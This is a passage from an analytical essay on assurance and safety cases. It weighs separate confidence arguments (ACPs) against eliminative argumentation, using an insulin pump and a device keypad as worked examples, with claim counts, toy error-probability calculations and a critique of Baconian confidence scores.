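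Ancient sceptics, whose arguments survive in the works of Sextus Empiricus, asked this kind of question about every belief. A person who keeps answering either gives new reasons for ever, comes back to a reason already given, or stops at something that has no further reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* discusses the modern schools that defend these options. Infinitists defend the first, coherentists the second, and foundationalists the third.

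All three appear in the small part of the pump's confidence argument that Hawkins and colleagues work out. That part is about the accuracy of the design documents.

| Reason in the pump's confidence argument | What happens when a reader asks why |
|---|---|
| There are no field reports that the word processor corrupts documents | The reader can ask whether users would notice corruption, whether they would report it, whether anyone searched the reports, and so on |
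| Testing and analysis of the finished pump would reveal an error in the documents | The chain returns to the safety argument, which relies on the documents |
| The patients are generally considered responsible | The chain stops, because the paper gives no further support |

The return to the safety argument looks like the most serious fault because premise 3 forbids it, but it does harm only if the testers took the expected doses from the design documents, which would make the argument circular. If the doses came from a clinical source, the results are an independent check on those documents, and the two lines of evidence agree. The diagram looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to find out where the doses came from.

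Argumentation theorists have discussed a very similar regress. According to Plumer, Ralph Johnson requires a good argument to have a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer answers foreseeable objections. The confidence argument serves much the same purpose. Trudy Govier replied that the answers will attract objections that need answers too, so the requirement leads to "a staircase that mounts forever".

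Plumer does not consider this kind of series harmful in itself, because each new reason adds to the justification. He borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, under which an endless series is acceptable if its benefits justify the extra material, and vicious if they don't or if the series is a symptom of a deeper fault. He adds that further reasons may be available even though a person has to stop giving them at some point. On this view, the makers of the pump do not have to write down every level of argument, but they do have to be able to answer the next question when somebody asks it.

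That works better in a meeting between a manufacturer and a regulator than in a document. Pumps stay in use for years, and the engineers who could have answered the next question may have left. Anyone reading the safety case then has only what those engineers wrote down.

### Being justified and showing it

William Alston's paper "Level Confusions in Epistemology" (1980) offers a different reply, aimed at premise 1. Alston distinguished being justified in a belief from having shown that one is justified. Showing that one is justified requires an argument about the belief and its grounds, while being justified may require only the grounds.

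If the testers ran the released version of the pump's software, with well-chosen tests and a sound table of expected doses, the manufacturer has good grounds for its claim about overdoses, even if nobody has written about version control. If they ran the wrong version, a long and persuasive fragment about version control does not improve those grounds. The regress shows at most that no one can finish showing that every assertion is justified. The assertions may still be justified, and the pump's safety case may still give good reason to believe that the pump is safe.

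*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) argues similarly that, in an assurance case, justified confidence in each premise and in the inference automatically gives confidence in the conclusion, so no special confidence argument is needed. Confidence in the conclusion does come from the premises and the inference, but some is lost along the way. In one of the calculations by Herd and colleagues, all the cited evidence is completely certain and every link has the belief of 0.95 described above, yet the belief in the top claim is only 0.86. The other 0.14 is uncertainty that comes entirely from the links. An author could therefore be confident in every step of an argument and still have less confidence in the conclusion than a regulator requires. Somebody has to consider the argument as a whole, whether or not doing so produces a second argument.

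Alston's distinction also leaves regulators with a practical problem. They do not watch the tests, so they cannot tell good grounds from bad ones unless someone shows them. A safety case exists to show them these grounds, and its writers cannot excuse a missing reason by replying that they were justified all along. But it is possible to finish showing something to a particular reader. Premise 1 becomes more reasonable if it requires argument only for assertions that the intended reader has some reason to doubt. The series of arguments then continues only as long as the reader has such reasons.

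Jarzębowicz and Wardziński followed a rule of this kind when they reviewed a safety case for another infusion pump. They observe that it is quite easy to raise doubts about every piece of information in an argument, but the doubts grow less and less believable. Their reviewer therefore recorded a doubt only if it seemed really credible. This rule misses doubts that never occur to anyone. If nobody thinks of the Bluetooth attacker, for instance, the series will stop too early without anyone noticing.

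### Where the separate layout stops

Hawkins and colleagues write that a team could often go on generating evidence for ever to gain a little more confidence. Their paper gives several rules for when to stop, although it does not present them as answers to a regress.

One rule for the part of a confidence fragment that gives the grounds for an assertion is to keep breaking down the claims until no reasonable observer would deny that the cited item is positive evidence for the claim above it. This contradicts premise 1, since it leaves some assertions without an argument because no reasonable observer disputes them.

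The rule sets a low bar, because evidence can be positive but far from sufficient. If a pump delivers one dose correctly, no reasonable observer would deny that this is some evidence that it always does. Whether the evidence is enough is left to the part of the fragment about residual deficits, where the rule does not apply. The rule also gives no reason to have exactly two arguments. If some evidence in the safety argument is beyond reasonable dispute, the same rule would let the author omit the confidence fragment for it.

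A team may also stop when further work on a deficit would cost more than its risk warrants. This again rejects premise 1, and it depends on an expert's estimate of how likely the assertion is to be false and how much the safety argument would be damaged if it were.

In a large safety case, the team may write fragments only for the assertions connected with the most significant reductions in risk. Applying this policy within the confidence argument would amount to rejecting premise 4. An assertion about test records affects patient safety less directly than an assertion about the pump, and an assertion about the auditing of those records affects it less directly still, so assertions at later levels would rarely be important enough to justify an argument.

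The levels do differ in this way, but an assertion's importance is a poor guide to how doubtful it is. The claim that the pump limits its maximum dose may matter more than any other and have excellent support. An assertion about a shared document may look minor but be poorly supported and affect a dozen fragments at once. The team also has to decide which assertions matter most before it has examined the ones it leaves out.

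The remaining way to stop the regress is to rely on human judgement instead of further argument. An assessor reads the confidence argument, asks questions, looks at some of the records and decides whether to believe it. Someone who takes this option accepts that the assertions need support but rejects the requirement in premise 1 that the support be an argument. Safety engineers already rely on such judgement, as Graydon did when he left reviewers to compare the pump's hazard goals with its hazard log.

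Human review also gives a defender the best explanation of why the series can stop after one confidence argument. An assessor can't see that a pump is adequately safe just by looking at it, but a good fragment about a test report ends in statements such as "the version number in the report is the version number of the release", which an assessor can check by opening two files. When the chain reaches facts that a competent person can check directly, another argument would add little. This explanation works for fragments about evidence but is much weaker for fragments about inferences, because no record settles whether mitigating the credible hazards makes a pump safe enough. The ACPs on evidence therefore survive the regress objection, as they survived the objection about classification, but the other ACPs become harder to defend.

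Ending the regress in review has drawbacks. Assessors may not write down their reasons, in which case the next assessor has to start again. Mayo and colleagues observed that experience affects confidence, so the outcome also depends on who does the review. Rushby warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. He also sees no satisfactory or generally agreed method for assessing arguments whose premises do not guarantee the conclusion.

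One remedy is to appoint people to challenge the developer's reasoning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says developers of the most capable AI systems are likely to have blind spots about their own work, and recommends challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. A regulator can choose these challengers carefully and track what they miss, to answer a sceptic who demands an argument that they are competent.

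Experience can support a method without adding a layer to any particular argument. Rushby observed in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious airplane incidents to faulty software requirements, but none to faulty software. He takes this record as a reason to trust the DO-178C guidelines, which give no explicit argument for their methods. He adds that the record becomes less relevant when engineers adopt new assurance methods or build new kinds of system, which is when people most want a safety case.

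### A toy calculation

Invented numbers can illustrate how much further levels of confidence argument could help. Suppose an inference in a safety argument is wrong with probability 0.1. A confidence argument gives its author and readers a chance to notice and correct the fault, but they miss it with probability 0.2. Each further level gives people another chance to notice the original fault, and they again miss it with probability 0.2, independently of the other checks.

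The probability that the fault is present and still undetected is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 after one check and 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 after two. After *n* checks it is 0.1 × 0.2ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. On these assumptions, an endless series of confidence arguments is not a problem. The first check lowers the probability by 0.08, the second by 0.016 and the third by 0.0032, and the team can stop when the next argument is no longer worth writing.

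This reasoning depends mostly on the assumption of independence. Hawkins and colleagues compare weaknesses shared by several lines of argument to common-mode failures. Herd and colleagues admit that some of their own calculations assume independence and that this assumption often fails, for example when several measurements come from the same dataset or the same AI model. In the pump's case, the designers, the testers and everyone who wrote a confidence fragment might all take the maximum dose from the same damaged document.

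We can represent this by adding a separate error that has probability 0.01 and that every check misses. If we assume for simplicity that the inference never contains both kinds of error, the probabilities add up to 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2ⁿ.

| Number of checks | Undetected error, independent checks only | Undetected error, with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
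| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0108 |
| 4 | 0.00016 | 0.01016 |

The total never falls below 0.01, however many levels the team adds. The shared error accounts for about 70 per cent of the remaining risk after two checks and more than 90 per cent after three. The third level cuts the risk by less than a quarter, from 0.014 to 0.0108, whereas it would have cut the risk to a fifth if there were no shared error.

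Real figures would be much harder to get, because nobody knows the chance that a given inference in a safety case is wrong. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that each level is a fresh look at the original fault. Someone who writes an argument about a confidence argument may check only whether it is well constructed, and never look at the pump again. A team also can't use the calculation alone to decide when to stop. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes how much confidence an argument provides from how much a decision requires, and 0.014 might be acceptable for a nuisance alarm but far too high for a fatal overdose.

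But the pattern does not depend on the exact figures, and it suggests a better use for the effort that a third level would take. Suppose that after two ordinary checks the team brings in an outsider who works out the maximum dose from clinical guidance instead of the design document. The outsider is as likely as the other checkers to miss an ordinary fault, but has a 50% chance of catching the shared one. This check reduces the probability of an undetected error from 0.014 to 0.0058, whereas a third ordinary check would reduce it only to 0.0108.

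## Does the split double the work without adding insight?

A team that stops after one confidence argument still has to write it, find someone to review it and keep it up to date. The third objection is that this work has no benefit. It combines two complaints, that separating the safety and confidence arguments makes a case larger than it needs to be, and that a reviewer learns nothing new from the extra material. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because an argument's length doesn't determine whether it is useful.

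Published complaints about size are usually warnings or impressions. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) warns that approaches like ACPs "may lead to complex confidence cases" and favours numerical estimates of confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, and lists additional work among the barriers to assessing confidence that the interviewees named. The researchers found interviewees through their own professional networks and asked about confidence methods of every kind, so the answers don't show how much work ACPs specifically add. The templates in the 2011 proposal give a more definite starting point.

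### Counting the claims

Hawkins and colleagues give templates for confidence fragments but no totals. The figures below come from counting the boxes in the templates and applying them to the top level of the insulin pump argument.

The template for an inference has four fixed claims: confidence in the inference is sufficient, credible support exists for it, the team has identified its assurance deficits, and the remaining deficits are acceptable. Each deficit adds two or three more claims: that it is acceptable, and one or both of the reasons for accepting it (counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or the safety argument is insensitive to the deficit).

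The template for evidence has a top claim and two sets of the same four claims, one for whether the evidence is trustworthy and one for whether it is appropriate. That makes nine fixed claims, again with two or three more for each deficit. The authors adapt this template for context when they discuss the pump's design documents.

The top level of the pump argument has six safety claims and five ACPs, one on an inference and four on context. Suppose the inference has one deficit and each item of context has two, one in trustworthiness and one in appropriateness.

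| Part of the confidence argument | Fixed claims | Claims about deficits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inference | 4 | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| Each item of context | 9 | 4–6 | 13–15 |
| All four items of context | 36 | 16–24 | 52–60 |
| Whole top level | 40 | 18–27 | 58–67 |

On these assumptions, every safety claim comes with about ten confidence claims, so the split would more than double the work if all claims took equal effort. But writing "the deficit is acceptable" takes a moment, while showing that a hazard list is complete may take weeks. The number of boxes is therefore a better guide to how much people have to read than to how much work the argument takes.

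The count is probably too low in some respects. It omits the four claims that head the overall confidence argument, and the support for the claims that "credible support exists", which the authors expect writers to break down until they reach evidence. It also assumes only one deficit under each heading, whereas the paper lists three for the design documents alone. Including all three raises that fragment to between 15 and 18 claims. With two deficits under every heading, the total for the top level would be 76 to 94. The partial expansion of the hypoglycaemia hazard, with five more safety claims, two inference ACPs and three context ACPs, would add another 51 to 59 on the original assumptions.

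In another respect the count may be too high, because it applies the full evidence template to items such as definitions. In its 2021 guidance, SCSC redraws the top level with seven ACPs. The inference, the definitions and the patient details have one each, and the design documents and the hazard list have two each. All seven fragments have essentially the same form as the inference template, so with one deficit each they would need 42 to 49 claims in total.

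### What the replies do to the count

Defenders can point out that the 2011 paper promises only a smaller core safety argument, so the total number of claims does not refute it. An engineer new to the project can read six claims and learn why the manufacturer thinks the pump is safe, but a regulator who has to judge the whole case still has 64 to 73 claims to read.

Selective coverage reduces the total much more. Hawkins and colleagues allow it for large arguments, and SCSC now advise authors to consider which assertions need a fragment because they play a critical role, are unusual, or are difficult to defend. The rest need no ACP. The count falls to between 19 and 22 if the team covers only the inference and the hazard list, and to between 13 and 15 if it covers only the hazard list. These reductions come from leaving the other assertions undefended.

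One fragment may also serve several links. This hardly helps at the top of the pump argument, where the four items of context are all different, but it could matter further down. If ten claims cite the same test report, ten full fragments would contain 130 to 150 claims. Arguing once that the report is trustworthy, and then separately that it is appropriate for each of the ten claims, would take 76 to 87, about two fifths fewer. SCSC similarly advise that arguments for conformance with standards should refer to existing arguments elsewhere in the case instead of repeating them.

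The most important reply is that a single argument would have to answer the same doubts. This doesn't change the total either, but it changes what the total shows, because some of the claims would exist in any careful safety case. The 58 to 67 claims divide as follows:

| What the claims do | Number | Would a careful single argument need them? |
|---|---|---|
| State that an assertion has credible support | 9 | Yes, in some form |
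| Name a deficit and give reasons for accepting it | 18–27 | Yes, in some form |
| State that the team has identified the deficits | 9 | Yes, if the case is to show that someone looked |
| State that confidence is sufficient or that the remaining deficits are acceptable | 22 | No, they summarise the claims beneath them |

By this count, the template adds about a third of the material and relocates the rest. For example, when Graydon replaced the hazard list's ACP with a goal, the support for that goal had to show that the list was complete. It is not fair to compare the template with an argument that looks shorter because its author never mentions the doubt.

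But confidence material can be relocated only if the old argument contained it, and the case that Jarzębowicz and Wardziński reviewed contained very little. It was a research case for the Open PCA infusion pump, with 96 claims among more than 600 elements. Of the reviewer's 127 doubts, only one concerned a premise that belonged in a confidence argument, and one more concerned a surplus premise whose role was unclear. Missing premises and incomplete inference rules were far more common. A separate confidence argument would therefore have been almost entirely new. The case was a draft written with little attention to confidence, so this finding does not contradict the complaint that industrial arguments ramble.

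Answering all 127 doubts in confidence fragments, at two or three claims each, would take 254 to 381 claims, far more than the 96 in the case itself. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński addressed only some of the doubts, and resolved several of these by correcting the main argument instead of adding a confidence argument. A team that repairs the safety argument whenever it can will have fewer residual deficits to discuss in the confidence argument.

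*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* recommends a more drastic cut, which would apply to both layouts. It attributes much of the clutter in assurance cases to writing work processes, project plans and analysis methods as claims, when flow diagrams, planning tools and recommended practices describe them better. A confidence argument consists largely of such claims. Replacing a branch about version control with a reference to the version-control records would shorten the diagram, but somebody would still have to check the records.

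### Boilerplate and information

A confidence claim gives a reviewer new information if it could be false on this project and the reviewer would act differently if it were. The 22 summarising claims fail this test because anyone who has read the claims beneath them already knows what they state. Whether the deficits pass is harder to judge.

Addressing the doubt about the word processor takes three claims: that the deficit is acceptable, that there are no field reports of defects in the program, and that testing the finished pump would expose an error in the design documents. The first two could appear unchanged in any safety case written with the same program, so a reviewer learns nothing about insulin pumps from them. The third is more useful because it shows that the tests also serve to catch mistakes in the documents, and a reviewer can ask whether they are suitable for that.

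In the 2021 version of the example, SCSC replace the word processor with a commercial modelling tool and add the deficit that the engineer who wrote the design document was relatively inexperienced. They accept this because of an additional independent review. This kind of fact differs from project to project, and a reviewer who learns it will want to know what the independent reviewer found. The same template can therefore contain both boilerplate and useful information, depending on what the authors know and are willing to admit.

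Some fragments have no deficits to report. Graydon sees "no reason to burden the arguer" with a fragment about whether the pump's hazard goals match its hazard log. If the arguer filled in the template anyway, it would contain its four fixed claims, including one that the remaining deficits are acceptable, even though there are none.

Checklists can multiply this kind of material. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* describes a method based on ACPs that uses a map of common characteristics to find uncertainties. For evidence produced by a process, for example, the map raises standard questions about the language, tool, mechanism and artefacts involved, which can lead to further questions. The map may help an author notice an overlooked tool, but it also produces much the same questions for every test report in the case.

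The review of the Open PCA pump gives mixed evidence on whether ACPs direct attention to the right places. The reviewer started with a list of five general types of doubt but soon found that searching freely worked better. When Jarzębowicz and Wardziński then sorted the 127 doubts, they were surprised that the groups resembled the three types of ACP. About 63 doubts concerned inferences, 56 concerned premises (including evidence) and 8 concerned context. ACPs therefore seem to mark the kinds of places where doubts arise.

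At the top of the pump argument, about 90 per cent of the confidence claims that the templates require are about context, compared with 6 per cent of the doubts in the review. The comparison is rough, because the top of the argument cites no evidence directly, and the reviewer might have classified an incomplete hazard list as a missing premise. Still, an author who fills in every template at this level will write most about context, whether or not the serious doubts are there.

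### Doubts that several lines of evidence share

Separation offers its clearest gain when a doubt affects several parts of the safety argument at once. Suppose a manufacturer claims that the pump never delivers more than the permitted dose, and supports this with bench tests, a simulation and an analysis of the code. All three take the permitted dose from the same table. In this invented case, the authors write a fragment for each item of evidence:

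| Evidence | Deficit in its fragment | Reason for accepting the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Bench tests | The dose table may contain an error | The simulation would reveal it |
| Simulation | The dose table may contain an error | The code analysis would reveal it |
| Code analysis | The dose table may contain an error | The bench tests would reveal it |

Each fragment follows the template, which allows authors to accept a deficit that other evidence covers. A reviewer who reads one fragment at a time could approve all three. Reading them together reveals that nobody has checked the table and that the three lines of evidence are much less independent than they look in the safety argument.

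Hawkins and colleagues assign the search for shared deficits to the overall confidence argument, and the 2021 guidance keeps it there. This is a good answer to the complaint that reviewers never learn anything new from a confidence argument, since finding these deficits depends on comparing fragments from different parts of the case.

However, the method gives writers little help in making the comparison. Neither the 2011 paper nor the 2021 guidance includes a template or a worked example for shared deficits. The suggested top structure of the confidence argument groups fragments by type, with separate branches for inferences, evidence and context. If the dose table also appears as context for a goal, the same doubt will appear in two branches. A list of deficits sorted by source would reveal the problem sooner, and the writer of a single argument could keep one too. But with the separate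 layout, writers already have to identify the deficits, and someone is responsible for reviewing them as a whole.

Selective coverage weakens this advantage. If the team writes a fragment only for the bench tests, the dose table appears once, with a note that the simulation would reveal an error. The confidence argument doesn't show that the simulation has the same weakness. Selective coverage reduces the size of the case more than the other replies do, but it also removes some of the material reviewers need to find shared doubts. To get both benefits, a team could list the sources behind every item of evidence in a short table and write full fragments only for the most important assertions.

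### Keeping two structures consistent

A safety case has to change with its system, so separation keeps adding work after the first version is finished. Suppose a new model of the pump gives small automatic correction doses when blood sugar is high. The existing argument defines a commanded infusion as one the patient requested, and an uncommanded infusion as any other delivery. An automatic dose would therefore count as uncommanded, just like a dose caused by a fault. The authors would have to revise both definitions, the design documents and the hazard list, and then reconsider the four confidence fragments that support them. On the assumptions used earlier, that means rereading 52 to 60 claims.

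A single argument would need the same revisions, and engineers would have to reconsider the same doubts. Keeping two arguments adds the job of checking that both still describe the same pump. ACPs help an engineer who changes the hazard list, because the mark leads to the fragment that defends it. They don't help an engineer who needs to find every fragment that relies on something in the safety argument. If the manufacturer replaces some bench tests with a cheaper analysis, the mark on the test evidence leads to the fragment about the tests, but not to the fragment about the design documents, where the risk of corruption is accepted because those tests would expose it. Engineers could add a cross-reference, but they would then have to maintain that as well.

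Removing a fragment can also leave an assumption unstated. In the two-hazard diagram, the ACP on the hazard list replaced the stated assumption that the list is complete and correct. If a team later removes the fragment at such an ACP because it is not worth maintaining, the team has to restore the assumption, or the case will no longer state it.

Document control can add to the work. SCSC discuss a modular case with four reports, each of which cites the exact issue number of the other three. Issuing a new version of one report means revising the other three, even if nothing else in them has changed. SCSC recommend a single index that records the current issue of every report, so that only the changed report and the index need a new issue. Their example concerns modules, not confidence arguments, but safety and confidence arguments in separate documents face the same problem and could use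 the same remedy.

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński ask how to keep the two arguments complete and consistent, and they write that engineers need efficient methods for doing so. They also observe that ACPs make it harder to show a reader both arguments together. They propose joining the two and reviewing them with checklists, but they did not measure how much effort this saves when a system changes.

Separation can also save maintenance work. If the manufacturer moves its testing to another laboratory, the claims about hypoglycaemia may stay unchanged, and only the fragments about the tests need review. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* applies the same principle to the parts of a system. It inserts an extra assumption between a system's guarantee and the guarantee of one of its components. This makes the case slightly larger, but when engineers replace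 the component, they have to re-examine only the link between the replacement's guarantee and the assumption, and can leave the argument for the system unchanged.

An extra boundary is worth having if changes tend to stay on one side of it. SCSC suggest a similar test for the interfaces between modules: whether each one adds flexibility or only adds work. By that test, there is a good case for ACPs on test evidence, since laboratories, tools and procedures can change while the claims about the pump stay the same. The hazard list is a poor place for a boundary, because a new hazard usually requires both a new claim in the safety argument and another check that the list is complete. Graydon gives a further reason to write the hazard list's completeness as an ordinary goal. A claim attached to the side of an argument applies to everything below it, which makes changes and reviews harder, whereas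 a goal affects only the step it supports.

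## Eliminative argumentation: confidence as doubts removed

When Graydon turned the completeness of the hazard log into a goal, he brought one doubt back into the main argument. Eliminative argumentation does this with every doubt that the person writing the case can find. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They trace its underlying principle, that people gain confidence in a claim by eliminating reasons to doubt it, to Francis Bacon. A successful test adds confidence only if it eliminates a particular doubt. If 15,000 successful tests eliminate the doubt that a system fails too often, another 15,000 add no more confidence.

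*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) presents the method as a defence against confirmation bias. It cites the official review of the Nimrod crash, which found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Hawkins and colleagues cited the same review when they proposed the separate layout, but the review did not test either approach.

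### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, write a typical step in an assurance case as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …". E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters, which are specific reasons why the claim, the evidence or the inference may fail. The list is deliberately left open because nobody ever knows all the defeaters.

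The report explains the three kinds of defeater with an example adapted from Toulmin, in which Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British citizen. The inference rule, which Toulmin would call the warrant, is that everyone born in Bermuda is a British citizen.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his British citizenship | Harry is not a British citizen |
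| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was born in London | The stated evidence is false, but Harry may still be British |
| Undercutting | The inference rule | Harry's parents were both foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda | Birth in Bermuda doesn't make Harry British, but he may have become British later |

Rebutting and undercutting defeaters are easy to confuse. A rebutting defeater, if true, makes the claim false, while an undercutting defeater, if true, only removes the reason for believing it.

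### From a claim to its evidence

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) applies these ideas to the keypad of a medical device. It starts with an ordinary GSN argument that the keypad's design will not cause people to enter wrong values. Three claims support this: users are unlikely to push several keys at once, the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and a key is unlikely to "bounce" (register one push twice). The GSN argument supports the claim about the markings with a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors, and it ends with that evidence.

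The authors then draw a second diagram, which they call a confidence map. It starts from the same claims, but the next level down consists of reasons to doubt them. This is the part about the markings, slightly reworded:

| | Design review | User logs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting defeater | Analysis of the design reveals ambiguities | Users made errors because they misread the markings |
| Evidence against it | The review found no ambiguities | The logs show no user errors |
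| Undermining defeater | The reviewers looked at an old design | The logs are inaccurate |
| Inference rule | If a review finds no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous | If nobody observed user errors, the markings are unambiguous |
| Undercutting defeaters | The review process was deficient | There were too few trials; the users were atypical; the conditions were atypical |

In the example, the team has eliminated all but the last two undermining and undercutting defeaters. Nobody has yet shown that the users and conditions in the trials were typical.

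The map puts the inference rules into words, so a reviewer can challenge them. In GSN, an arrow runs from the claim about the markings to the logs, and readers have to work out for themselves which rule that step relies on. Once written down, the rule "If nobody observed user errors, the markings are unambiguous" looks weak, because ten engineers in a bright office might never press a wrong key that a patient would press at night. An ACP on the arrow would only mark where this doubt belongs. A justification, which Rushby prefers, would state the rule but leave nowhere to argue about it.

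The step to the top claim also relies on a rule, which is that if the team has mitigated all the design errors it identified, then entry errors caused by the keypad design are under control. The rule's undercutting defeater is that the team has not identified every relevant design error. The same kind of doubt about the insulin pump is attached to the hazard list, at ACP.A2, whereas in the map it is attached to the step that depends on the list.

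An author could also write this doubt as a rebutting defeater, "the keypad has some other design error". So the three kinds of defeater are no easier to tell apart than safety claims and confidence claims. But misplacing a doubt does less harm here, because either version would appear in the same diagram, close to the claim it casts doubt on. In the separate layout, a misplaced premise ends up in the other argument, which the reader may not have.

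The map is also fairly compact. It has 14 elements, compared with three in the GSN argument for the same claim about the markings. Covering the six undermining and undercutting defeaters with the 2011 template for evidence would take 30 to 36 claims, 18 of which appear whatever the doubts are.

Part of the saving comes from leaving out reasons. The map gives a reason for dismissing only one of the four doubts that the team has supposedly eliminated. That doubt is that the review process was deficient, and the reason given is that the review followed accepted practice for the design of human–computer interaction. The map gives no reason for dismissing the other three, including the doubt that the reviewers looked at an old design. This is a small illustration in a four-page paper, but a regulator who received a real case like it would have a list of doubts and, for most of them, only the author's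 word that they don't matter.

### From a separate confidence case to a single argument

Eliminative argumentation was originally closer to the separate layout than its present form suggests. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues write that the best way to argue for confidence is to separate the system case from the confidence case, as Hawkins and colleagues had suggested. They distinguish between justifying a claim, which is done with argument and evidence, and justifying belief in the claim, which is done by identifying and eliminating defeaters.

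Their example is a small program made of four blocks of code. They are looking for "egregious" errors, which make a program fail every time it runs the faulty statement. A single successful test has run through blocks 1, 2 and 4. The system case has only three elements: the claim that the program has no egregious errors, the supporting claim that no block has any, and the test as evidence for that. An ACP on the link to the test leads to a separate confidence case, also drawn in GSN. Its top claim is that the team has eliminated all the defeaters at that point, and it has one branch for each kind of defeater. An "S" or a "C" before each element's name shows which case it belongs to.

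They also translate the 2011 template into their own terms. Assurance deficits become defeaters, credible support becomes the argument that eliminates them, and the claim that the remaining deficits are acceptable becomes a claim that confidence is sufficient despite the remaining defeaters. So in 2012 they disagreed with Hawkins and colleagues about what a confidence argument should contain, but agreed that it should be separate from the safety argument.

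The confidence map of 2013 is still a second diagram beside a GSN argument, and it repeats some of the same claims and evidence. By 2015 the second diagram had replaced the GSN argument. Goodenough's slides, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015), start from the claim that a system is acceptably reliable. Below this he places the doubt that the code contains errors a static analysis could detect, then the results of an analysis that found none, and then doubts about those results. One is that the tools cannot detect some errors, and another is that nobody analysed part of the code. An undercutting defeater is that other kinds of error, such as timing errors and mistaken requirements, may also make the system unreliable. The claim is supported only by eliminating doubts, and Goodenough calls this support indirect.

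A longer Software Engineering Institute report in the same year named the method. Diemert and colleagues write that the original form did not let authors support a claim with narrower claims. They now allow this because people find a complex claim easier to argue in parts, so in practice the method combines doubts with some of the positive reasoning of an ordinary safety argument. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, call it a contrary approach to the traditional positive argument, and their tools also support it.

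This history weakens one common reason for preferring a single argument, namely that it makes authors face their doubts. A team can list defeaters and eliminate them one by one in either layout, and Goodenough and colleagues have done so in both.

### Counting the doubts

The method also includes a score for confidence. If a team has identified *n* defeaters and eliminated *i* of them, its confidence is *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*". Goodenough and colleagues call this a Baconian probability. It ranges from 0|*n* (no confidence) to *n*|*n* (total confidence).

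For the small program, the successful test eliminates three of the four rebutting defeaters, one for each block it ran. A deductive proof eliminates the only undercutting defeater. None of the three undermining defeaters has been eliminated, including the possibility that the method for judging the test result is unreliable. The score is therefore 4|8, meaning that four of the eight defeaters have been eliminated. The score for the keypad markings is 4|6, which counts only the most specific doubts, those at or nearest the ends of the branches.

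The score does not estimate how likely a claim is to be true. Suppose each block of the program has one chance in a thousand of containing an egregious error. Before any test, the probability that the whole program is free of such errors is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. After the test has cleared three blocks, it is 0.999. The probability has hardly changed, although the score for rebutting defeaters has risen from 0|4 to 3|4. The authors think the score better explains why the test should make people more confident. It does give a better record of what the test covered, but someone deciding whether to use the program would still want to know that it was very probably free of these errors even before the test.

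A score can also fall when knowledge improves. Suppose a reviewer of the keypad asks whether the logs include mistakes that a user corrected before confirming the dose. If they don't, the absence of errors in the logs is much weaker evidence than it seemed. The team investigates and finds that the logs record every key press.

| Stage | Eliminated | Identified | Still open | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
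| Original map | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| The reviewer asks about corrected mistakes | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.57 |
| The team checks the logs | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0.71 |

At the second stage the keypad is unchanged and the team understands its evidence better, yet the score looks worse. Goodenough and colleagues warn against reading the score as a fraction and advise looking at the number of doubts that remain open. But that number also rises when the reviewer asks a good question. A team that thought of only one doubt and eliminated it would score 1|1 with no doubts open, which is total confidence by definition.

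Combining scores is also difficult because two branches of an argument may share a doubt. Suppose the team has eliminated *i* of *m* defeaters in one branch, *j* of *n* in another, and *k* of the *p* defeaters that apply only to the claim above them. According to the 2012 report, the combined score is (*i* + *j* + *k*)|(*m* + *n* + *p*) if the branches share no defeaters. If all the defeaters in one branch also occur in the other, it is (max(*i*, *j*) + *k*)|(max(*m*, *n*) + *p*). For two branches at 2|3 and one open doubt about the step that joins them, the combined score is 4|7 if the branches share no defeaters and 2|4 if they share all of them.

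Counting a shared doubt once prevents a team from claiming credit for the same work twice, but it also hides how much depends on that doubt. If the bench tests, the simulation and the code analysis of the insulin pump all use an unchecked dose table, the table adds one open doubt to the total, the same as a doubt about the bench tests alone.

### Why the score cannot be added up

Graydon, who also wrote the critique of context, objects to the arithmetic. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) returns to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's definition of Baconian probabilities. One of Cohen's examples is the biologist Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can distinguish colours. Von Frisch put sugar on a blue card and checked whether bees came back to it. The bees might have been recognising the card's shape or smell, so he varied those as well.

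Cohen orders such variables, beginning with the one most likely to prove a hypothesis wrong. Each test varies everything the earlier tests varied, plus one more variable. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has therefore survived everything that a rival stuck at the third has survived, and more. The score *i*|*n* means that test *i* is the last one the hypothesis passed. Scores are ranks, like places in a race. They show which hypothesis is ahead but not by how much, and adding them together makes no sense.

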